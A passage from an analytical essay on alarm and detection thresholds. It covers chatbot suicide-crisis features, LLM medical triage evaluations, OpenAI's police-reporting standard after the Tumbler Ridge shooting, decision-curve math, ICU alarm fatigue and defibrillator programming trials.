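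The human review should remove many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose the software flags 10,000 conversations, of which 500 are real crises. If the reviewers pass on 90% of the real crises and 5% of the others, they send 450 justified messages and 475 mistaken ones. The PPV rises from 5% to about 49%, but the reviewers miss 50 crises. A company might therefore let its software flag conversations fairly freely if people check them before anything else happens.

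The review also takes time. An hour is quick for a staff of reviewers but could be too long for someone who is about to act, and the friend may be asleep by then. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service.

Telling the user before the review is honest, and it may prompt them to call the friend themselves. It also warns somebody who doesn't want to be stopped. The user can remove the contact at any time, and Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that they could also switch to an account without one.

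A bigger weakness is that many users may never learn that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked her editor and several other users, and none had received a notice about it. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reports "good adoption" but has given no figures. If one user in ten had added a contact, the feature could reach at most about a tenth of the people in crisis, however good the detection was.

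Waiting for a crisis before mentioning the feature seems to be a mistake. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so, as the psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR, those who have never confided in anyone may be reluctant to name a contact. In Whiteside's focus groups, people who had been suicidal wanted to choose somebody in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Wilcox would offer the feature to every user before any emergency, which would add one screen to OpenAI's sign-up. This might have worked for someone like Rottenberg, who had a close friend and had spent the previous summer climbing mountains.

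### Medical emergencies in ordinary words

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They gave it 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had said the symptoms weren't serious. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

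In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health did not under-rate the emergency in any of its 128 answers. It did much worse on the four emergency cases in the main set, which covered a serious asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. In 33 of 64 answers (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Asthma accounted for 28 of these errors. In one case, the chatbot identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign that breathing was failing, then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

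Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing. This is plausible, and other detectors also have difficulty with slow illness. But two conditions are limited evidence for the conclusion, and the 52% figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same four emergencies. It kept the medical facts the same and changed only the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

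| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Graders had to assign each free-text answer to the rewritten cases a single level of urgency. Every answer that under-rated a case was put in the "24 to 48 hours" category, but these answers typically advised the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, blood sugar was high. A doctor who checked two of them considered them safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, and the six models under-rated the version of that case without test results more than any other case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues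 didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show that its failures were harmless, but they do show that one percentage can't describe how safe a chatbot is for patients.

Newer models have mostly done better in later tests. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 cases in Chinese, half of which were emergencies. Four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, sent every emergency to hospital. Kimi 3.0 did so in 98.7% of its answers to those cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 93.3%. The models sent at most 4% of the other cases to an emergency department, so they weren't treating every case as an emergency.

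An explanation that fits most of a person's symptoms can be dangerous if another possible cause kills quickly. Both urologists who reviewed the answers were concerned about Claude's advice in one unusual case. A 58-year-old man with diabetes had a low fever and numbness and swelling between his legs, which can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Claude attributed the numbness partly to his diabetes and recommended an ordinary appointment "today or tomorrow", with emergency care only if he developed more fever, swelling or pain.

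Language models made more errors on breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), respiratory doctors assessed answers to 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The models' advice also sometimes changed when the researchers repeated a question about ten days later.

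Models are probably worse at recognizing atypical emergencies, though the evidence is a few cases, and slow onset alone doesn't seem to make them miss an emergency. Cai and colleagues included urinary infections that had led to sepsis, and Qwen 3.8-MAX, the most accurate model overall, rated all of them correctly. If the armchair man's daughter typed that he had a urine infection, was confused and was breathing fast, a current chatbot would very likely tell her to take him to hospital.

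A user may type that her father is sleepy on his new antibiotics and ask whether that is normal. The chatbot needs to ask whether he is confused, how fast he is breathing and when he last passed urine. Tests with a single message can't give credit for such questions, even though 37% of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues analyzed contained a question. Real users also leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice, according to studies that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the decisive test will be real-world triage, where human clinicians still have the advantage.

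### Threats to other people

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its software flagged posts about gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, but the company did not tell the police.

At that time, OpenAI reported users only if its reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning in the shooter's account.

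After the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it had made the standard "more flexible". In the letter, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explains that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if a user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. O'Leary dates the change to "several months ago", so the company may well have loosened the standard before the shooting. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

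The new standard would have caught this account, but that is weak evidence that the standard is good, because anyone can loosen a rule until it covers a known case. It is harder to find out how many harmless people the standard now covers too, and O'Leary gives no figures on that.

Suppose that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and that five belong to people who will attack somebody.

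| Standard | Future attackers reported, of 5 | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: reports 1% of harmless users | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Flexible: reports 5% of harmless users | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

With these invented numbers, the flexible standard leads to reports on two more attackers and 400 more harmless people. Many people would accept 200 mistaken reports to stop one mass shooting, if reporting the attacker reliably stopped it. But the police would have to investigate 504 people, most of whom had committed no crime, and might miss the four attackers. A mistaken report can also do much more harm than an awkward call from a friend, because it can bring armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a story.

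David Eby, British Columbia's premier, told Global News that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, and he called for a national minimum. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues instead that companies should be more open about what they do. These proposals are compatible, but openness should probably come first, because a government can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how many people companies already report and how many of those reports prove justified.

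### Keywords, classifiers and homework

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts. In 2025, the Associated Press found that one such program, Gaggle, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One former student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

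More than a third of these alarms were therefore real by the officials' standard. The officials counted anything that deserved attention, which is much more common than a death, so this rate can't be compared directly with the PPV of 6% for suicide. The figures also can't show how many pupils in trouble the software missed.

A keyword rule doesn't use context, so it cannot tell a college essay from a confession. It flags "this exam makes me want to die" and misses "everyone will be better off soon". Pupils can also learn which words to avoid. A learned classifier can use the rest of the conversation, so in principle it can tell an essay from a confession and recognize a threat that contains no violent words.

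Classifiers can also fail in stranger ways. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner for the 988 crisis line. One patient described suicidal thoughts that included a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of that case without blood test results, but in none of the 16 that added normal results. Only four of the 14 suicide-related cases triggered it at all. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, which is the reverse of what a clinician would want. A simple keyword rule would presumably have treated the case the same way with and without the blood tests, because the patient's words about suicide hadn't changed.

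The best design probably combines a short list of explicit statements with a classifier, much as a hospital can add hard limits to a learned score. Any statement on the list would always bring up a crisis line, whatever else the message contained. Showing a crisis line to someone quoting a song does little harm, so many false alarms from the list are acceptable. The classifier would look for less obvious signs and send the worst cases to human reviewers. Neither a keyword nor a classifier score should be enough by itself to justify calling the police.

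### The objection from privacy

People confide in chatbots partly because nobody else is listening. If they learn that software scans every conversation and that strangers may read some of them, those with the most to hide may stop writing or move to an unmonitored chatbot. Monitoring would then reduce the evidence it depends on, and a suicidal person who would otherwise have received at least a crisis line number might not get even that.

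The usual reply is that confidentiality has never been absolute. In many places a therapist may or must break it when a patient threatens to kill someone, and people still go to therapy. Companies can also limit the intrusion. With Trusted Contact, the user chooses who receives the alert, people at OpenAI read a conversation only after software flags it, and the contact never sees what the user wrote.

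The reply works well for Trusted Contact because the user has agreed to it and can withdraw. It is weaker for reports to the police, which users haven't agreed to. The justification for those reports is protecting the potential victim, who didn't agree to be put in danger either. That supports reporting a credible threat against somebody, but it is a poor reason to report everyone who writes something violent, since most of them endanger nobody.

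## Setting the threshold

A company that reports threats to the police has to decide how likely an attack must be before it calls them. The designers of a home system for the man in the armchair face the same decision about ambulances. Even if they knew that his chance of being in danger was exactly 7%, they couldn't tell whether the system should call until they decided how much good a needed ambulance does and how much harm a needless one does.

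### The rule for acting

Let p be the probability that he is in danger, B the benefit of intervening if he is, and C the cost of intervening if he isn't. Intervening is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

This rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a needed call to his daughter does 19 times as much good as a needless one does harm. Then B is 19, C is 1, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Out of 20 calls made at exactly that probability, on average one would be needed and do 19 units of good, while the other 19 would be needless and do 1 unit of harm each, so the total good would equal the total harm.

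An unneeded ambulance does more harm than an unneeded phone call because it takes a crew away from other patients. If C rises to 5 and B stays at 19, the threshold is 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%. If the crew would have to break down his door, C might be 19, and the threshold would be 50%.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this approach for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies it to surgery for ovarian tumors. A common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% chance of cancer, which means accepting up to nine needless operations for each needed one. But discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 needless operations for each needed one, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5. This disagreement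 is largely about how bad each kind of mistake is, so better data on tumors wouldn't remove it.

These ratios apply to a system's least certain alarms. Its other alarms are more likely to be real, so a system with accurate probabilities and a threshold of 5% should have a PPV above 5%. If only 3% of its alarms are real, its probabilities are too high.

Developers often pick the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the base rate. If one person in 1,000 has an emergency on a given day, the threshold would be 0.1%. The designer would then be accepting 999 needless calls for each needed one, probably without knowing it.

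### Calibrated probabilities and honest values

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 20 cases rated at 5% is a real emergency. AUROC can't detect miscalibration because it depends only on how a model ranks cases. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The model's AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and would probably decline a biopsy.

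Uncalibrated scores are common. Examples include the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham and the vision models that overrate the danger in harmless scenes. Developers can correct a score if they have enough cases, but emergencies are rare. To see even 20 emergencies among cases given a 5% chance of being one, they would need about 400 such cases.

B and C are harder to check because they are partly value judgments. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies would be worth doing to find one dangerous cancer. If the answer is ten, the threshold is 10%. The man's daughter could similarly say how many needless calls she would accept for each one he needed.

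A more careful method is to give a cost to each of the four possible outcomes. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) do this in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*:

| | Diseased | Not diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Do not intervene | 95 | 0 |

Treating a diseased patient still carries a loss of 15, because treatment has drawbacks and sometimes fails. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, C is 5, and the threshold is 5 ÷ 85, or 5.9%. A designer who assumed that treatment always works would set B at 95 and get a threshold of 5%, which is slightly too low. The error is much larger for an illness that treatment barely affects.

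The probability and the benefit also have to refer to the same event. If p is the probability of sepsis, B is the average benefit of helping someone with sepsis, including the people who would have recovered anyway. If p is the probability of dying without help, B is the benefit for people who would otherwise die, which is much larger. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that mixing the two counts the bad outcome twice. When the model predicts the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, they use a different formula:

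threshold = harm of treatment ÷ share of the risk that treatment removes

Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of its users an equally serious side effect. The threshold is 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or a 10% risk of a heart attack. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

This formula also links the two numbers left open in the definition of danger: r, the lowest risk worth responding to, and b, the smallest worthwhile drop in risk. If an ambulance removes 40% of the man's risk of serious harm, and b is two percentage points, then r is 0.02 ÷ 0.40, or 5%.

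The basic rule compares acting now with never acting. A system that will take another reading in ten minutes can wait, so B should be the benefit of acting now rather than in ten minutes. That benefit is usually small for sepsis, so one more reading may be worth having, but for cardiac arrest it is nearly the whole benefit of acting. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this with two thresholds, between which a doctor orders a test before deciding. But the system needs a limit on how many times it can wait, or it could put off the call all night.

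### Comparing detectors by net benefit

A designer who has chosen a threshold can use it to compare detectors. Decision curve analysis does this with a measure called net benefit, which subtracts the false alarms from the emergencies caught after weighting them by their cost:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The threshold probability t satisfies t ÷ (1 − t) = C ÷ B, where C is the harm of a false alarm and B is the benefit of catching an emergency. At a threshold of 5%, a false alarm counts one-nineteenth as much as a caught emergency.

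In the earlier example, 10,000 people are watched for a day and 10 of them have an emergency. The alarm in that example, the sensitive alarm, catches 9 of the emergencies and raises 100 false alarms. A strict alarm catches 7 and raises 10 false alarms. Both alarms have fixed settings. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 people of each alarm and of sending help to everyone. Sending help to nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

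| Threshold | False alarms that cancel out one caught emergency | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm | Help for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 8.0 | 6.9 | −91 |
| 5% | 19 | 3.7 | 6.5 | −516 |
| 20% | 4 | −16.0 | 4.5 | −2,488 |

A net benefit of 3.7 is as good as catching 3.7 emergencies with no false alarms. The sensitive alarm catches two more emergencies than the strict one but raises 90 more false alarms, or 45 for each extra emergency caught. It is the better choice only if catching an emergency is worth more than 45 false alarms, which means a threshold below about 2.2%. For ambulances, with a threshold of about 21%, the sensitive alarm would be worse than no alarm.

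A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the threshold, such as by picking the range where a favorite model looks best. Researchers should first agree on a reasonable range, then check whether the model beats the alternatives across that whole range. They should compare it with helping everyone, even when that comparison seems silly. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

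Net benefit credits a detector for every emergency it flags, even if nobody responds, which is an important limitation when evaluating alarms.

### 187 alarms per bed per day

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units. In 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes. If each alarm took a minute to deal with, they would take up a quarter of the nurse's shift.

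In a study of 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recording channels, produced 45% of the alarms, so the rate for a typical patient may be different, but the problem extended well beyond that patient. There were 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly. Excluding a patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of these alarms were for true episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, all of them life-threatening.

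False alarms can lead staff to miss real ones. In a case the press reported in 2010, a patient's monitor at an American hospital repeatedly signaled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarm. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The case would still count as a success in a test of the monitor's sensitivity, because the monitor detected the low heart rate.

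### How people respond to false alarms

Fairly strong laboratory evidence shows that people ignore unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real.

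If responders did the same with the two alarms in the net benefit example, they would answer 8% of the sensitive alarm's calls and 41% of the strict one's. On average, 0.7 of the 10 people in danger would get help with the sensitive alarm and 2.9 with the strict one. Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms as unreliable as 8%, and students in a laboratory know that nobody will die, so these figures only suggest how badly a sensitive alarm could perform.

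Evidence from hospitals is more mixed. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* describes 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. The researchers counted the alarms from each child's monitor in the previous two hours that had needed no action, then timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to the next potentially critical alarm.

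| Alarms needing no action, previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward | Time by which nurses had answered 75% of alarms, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

On the ward, the median response was no slower after 80 or more such alarms than after fewer than 30. The slowest responses did differ: after 80 or more, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. However, the study was too small to adjust for workload, and nurses whose patients' monitors sound constantly may respond more slowly because they are busier.

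A larger study in Philadelphia, of 100 children and 38 nurses, did adjust for such factors, and the effect disappeared. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action did not affect response times. Nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond if they had one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 for other alarms. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the average response to alarms that did need action was under a minute.

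These nurses seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered, and Swedish emergency staff also appear to put the worst alarms first. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a mild one. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to delay confirmation of severe alarms by one second, but only about five to delay confirmation of mild ones by the same amount. Confirming an alarm may only mean pressing a button, so these times can't show whether anyone helped the patient.

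Drivers also don't always respond less when warnings are less reliable. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low, and some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate probably matters most when responders have no other information. A nurse knows the patient and can see what kind of alarm it is, but the man's daughter may get only a buzz from her phone, so her position is much like the students'.

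### Counting the alarms that somebody answers

Suppose one detector has a sensitivity of 95% but raises so many false alarms that people answer only 40% of its calls. A stricter detector has a sensitivity of 80%, and people answer 85% of its calls. Out of 100 emergencies, the first brings help to 38 people (0.95 × 0.40) and the second to 68 (0.80 × 0.85). Choosing between them by sensitivity alone would leave 30 more people in every 100 without help.

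This assumes that people answer real and false alarms equally often. If they could recognize the real ones and answered 75% of those, the first detector would bring help to 71 people and be slightly better than the second. Designers therefore need to measure how often people answer real alarms. They can also raise that rate without changing the threshold, by including the reason for the alarm in the message. For example, "Breathing 24 times a minute since noon, usually 14" gives a daughter much more information than "check on Dad".

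### Ways to cut alarms

Changing a limit can remove most alarms. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* analyzed more than 150,000 hours of monitoring on general wards. An oxygen limit of 80% produced 88% fewer alarms than a limit of 88%, and a 15-second delay before sounding removed 71% of the rest. Together, the two changes would leave about 3.5% of the original alarms.

The delay is much safer than the other change. Fifteen seconds hardly matters when low oxygen after surgery often lasts an hour. But the breathing of a patient on ordinary air might have to drop by half before his saturation fell to 80%. The analysis was also retrospective, so it could show how many alarms would disappear but not what would happen to patients without them.

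A less drastic option is to fit the limits to the patient. One patient in San Francisco had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130–135. Nobody had raised the standard limit of 130, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, cites a study in which adjusting heart and breathing limits by 15% cut the alarms that needed no action by 43% without compromising safety.

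Nurses don't always have time to make such adjustments, so *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluated software that prompts them. If somebody silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, for example, the monitor suggested a new limit. Alarms of the targeted types fell by only 4.7% overall. Heart rate, breathing and blood pressure alarms fell by 9–16%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed. Afterwards, fewer nurses reported that somebody had ignored an important alarm. The evidence for this modest benefit is limited, because the study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group and two of the researchers worked for the monitor's manufacturer.

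Fewer alarms may not be enough to change how staff respond. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses dealt with 38.9% of alarms effectively before they received a manual on managing them. Afterward, they dealt with 46.9% effectively but still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half.

The best remedy is to give the detector better evidence, so that it can raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart in San Francisco, heartbeats were plainly visible in at least one of the seven recording channels. Software that checked all seven could have avoided most of those alarms. The man's system could check his wristband against the camera before concluding that he had stopped breathing.

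### The case for leaning toward sensitivity

Designers in almost every safety-related field set their limits low to avoid missing anything. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. There is a serious argument for it, since a needless visit wastes an hour while a missed infection can kill. Alarm fatigue is also uncertain, as the Philadelphia study shows, whereas a person the system never flags gets no help from it.

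Death is irreversible, which is a good reason for a low threshold, but B already accounts for this. If his family thinks a needed call is worth 99 needless ones, the threshold falls from 5% to 1%. A designer who then lowers it further because death is irreversible is counting that reason twice.

Responses that do little harm when they aren't needed also justify low thresholds, though not as low as they first appear to, because each false alarm makes people less likely to answer the next real one. Suppose that each false alarm lowers the chance of an answer by one percentage point. With B at 19, that adds 0.19 to C. For a phone call, C rises from 1 to 1.19 and the threshold only from 5% to 5.9%. For a spoken question, C rises from 0.1 to 0.29 and the threshold nearly triples, from 0.5% to 1.5%. Most of the question's C then comes from the man learning to mumble "okay" without listening.

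The number of alarms each responder receives depends on who responds. The smartwatch that detects a stopped pulse calls for help by mistake so rarely that its owner won't learn to ignore it. But the mistaken calls from a million watches all go to the same emergency services. So even for the same watch and emergency, a low threshold could be right for alerts to the wearer's family but wrong for alerts to a dispatcher.

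It therefore makes sense to favor sensitivity in a home alarm that alerts one relative a few times a year about something deadly. It was a poor policy for the monitors in San Francisco, where many alarms, even when correct, were for heart rhythms that needed no treatment.

### Who should set the values

A manufacturer shouldn't choose B and C alone. People will blame it for a death its device missed, while false alarms mostly burden families and ambulance crews, so it has a reason to set the threshold too low. It must still supply calibrated probabilities and publish how many alarms each setting would produce.

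Setting the threshold takes knowledge from several people. Doctors can estimate how much early antibiotics help. Ambulance services know how needless trips harm other patients, and they should have a say in any threshold that sends them out. The man should decide how many interruptions he will tolerate, and his daughter should decide how often she is willing to be woken. Each of them could say how many needless alarms they would accept for each needed one, which is easier to think about than a probability.

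*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett et al., 2025) reports that Israeli hospitals may choose who sets alarm limits, but most have let only physicians do it, not the nurses who answer the alarms, which delays changes that patients need. For a home system, a sensible compromise is to have doctors and emergency services fix a safe range and let the family choose a threshold within it.

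### Different people, places and hours

The threshold should change when B or C changes. These invented values show how much it can vary for the same man with the same illness.

| Response | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse down the corridor looks in | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |
| His daughter gets a call in the afternoon | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| His daughter gets a call at 3 a.m. | 19 | 2 | 9.5% |
| An ambulance comes | 19 | 5 | 21% |

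The night-time threshold may be too high. If nobody would otherwise check on him until eight, a call at 3 a.m. gets him help five hours sooner, which could easily double its benefit. B would then be 38, and the threshold would return to 5%. A designer who reduces alarms at night because people want quiet may be reducing them when a missed alarm would leave the person alone for longest.

His age and medical history usually belong in the probability. If he is three times as likely as his neighbor to develop sepsis, a calibrated model already gives him a higher p, and he will cross the 5% threshold sooner. Lowering the threshold as well would count the same risk twice. The threshold should differ for him only if help would do him more or less good, or if a needless visit would harm him more, for example because strangers at the door terrify him.

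If his system uses limits on raw measurements, however, somebody has to adjust those limits to his body, even if his family has the same values as everyone else.

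## Choosing the response: asking, warning, calling for help, acting

If the man in the armchair has a 7% chance of being in danger, his system could take more readings, ask how he feels, phone his daughter, call an ambulance, or unlock the front door for the crew. Each step does more harm than the one before if he turns out to be fine, so each needs its own probability threshold. With the values used earlier, a spoken question is worthwhile at 0.5%, an afternoon call to his daughter at 5%, and an ambulance at 21%.

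Those thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. To choose between a milder response (1) and a stronger one (2), the designer has to compare the extra benefit with the extra cost. The stronger response is better if:

p > (C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>) ÷ [(B<sub>2</sub> − B<sub>1</sub>) + (C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>)]

Suppose he may have sepsis. Calling his daughter has a benefit of 19 and a downside of 1. Calling an ambulance, which gets him treated a little sooner, has a benefit of 29 and a downside of 5. The ambulance is the better choice only if the probability of sepsis is above 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. If his heart may have stopped, his daughter would arrive too late to do much good, so the benefit of calling her might be only 1. The ambulance is then better than calling her above 4 ÷ 28, or about 14%, and calling only his daughter is never the best choice. The system should therefore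 skip some steps, such as this call, in some emergencies.

### Shocking a heart without asking

An implanted defibrillator can't wait for the patient to answer, because a person whose heart has stopped pumping loses consciousness within seconds. Its basic trigger is a hand-written rule. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the device prepares to treat when the heart rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time.

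A heart can also race because the person is running upstairs or has a less dangerous rhythm that starts in the upper chambers. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* lists three ways to avoid needless shocks. Doctors can raise the rate limit or lengthen the wait before treatment. They can have the device try a short burst of rapid pacing, which often ends the rhythm without a painful shock. Or they can turn on checks that distinguish rhythms, for example by how suddenly the fast beats began and how regular they are.

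Doctors originally programmed these devices to treat quickly because they reasonably assumed that delay was dangerous. The MADIT-RIT trial tested that assumption on 1,500 patients who had a defibrillator because they were at risk of a lethal rhythm. It randomly assigned each patient's device one of three programs. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device treated it under each program.

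| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional program | High-rate program | Delayed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

If a patient's heart raced at 180 beats a minute for 20 seconds, only the conventional program would respond. At 220 beats a minute for five seconds, both the conventional and high-rate programs would respond, but the rhythm would end before the delayed program responded.

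The trial followed patients for an average of 1.4 years. Its results are hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in two groups. A ratio of 0.21 means patients in one group had a first needless treatment, whether pacing or a shock, at 21% of the rate in the conventional group.

| Outcome, compared with the conventional program | High-rate program | Delayed program |
|---|---|---|
| First needless treatment | 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
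| Death from any cause | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Both new programs cut needless treatment by more than three-quarters, and both reductions were highly significant. Deaths fell significantly with the high-rate program (P = 0.01) but not with the delayed one (P = 0.06). The confidence intervals for deaths are wide, so the true reduction could be much less than half. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial. The trial is still strong evidence that responding faster and to more rhythms did not help these patients, and doing so probably harmed some of them.

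It is less clear how the conventional program raised the death rate. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, a later analysis of the trial, linked both needless treatment and justified shocks to a higher risk of death, but found no such link for justified pacing. Shocks may damage the heart, but sicker patients also have more rhythms that trigger shocks. Sicker patients can't account for the difference between the programs, though, because patients were assigned to the programs at random.

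Other studies support waiting. In PREPARE, 9% of patients with less aggressive device settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of patients with more conventional settings in earlier trials. The PREPARE patients did not faint more often. In ADVANCE III, a randomized trial, some devices waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 before treating, instead of 18 out of 24. The longer wait reduced needless shocks, again without more fainting.

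*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* explains why waiting can be safe. Ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, is generally fatal without treatment, but ventricular tachycardia covers many fast rhythms, some of which end by themselves. A shock that ends one of these fast rhythms doesn't prove that the patient would have died without it, so a manufacturer that counts every such shock as a life saved overstates B, the benefit of acting.

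### Public defibrillators and insulin pumps

A public defibrillator starts with much better evidence, because a bystander has already seen someone collapse and stuck the pads to their chest. The device only has to determine whether a shock can correct the heart rhythm, and on many models a person still presses the button to deliver the shock.

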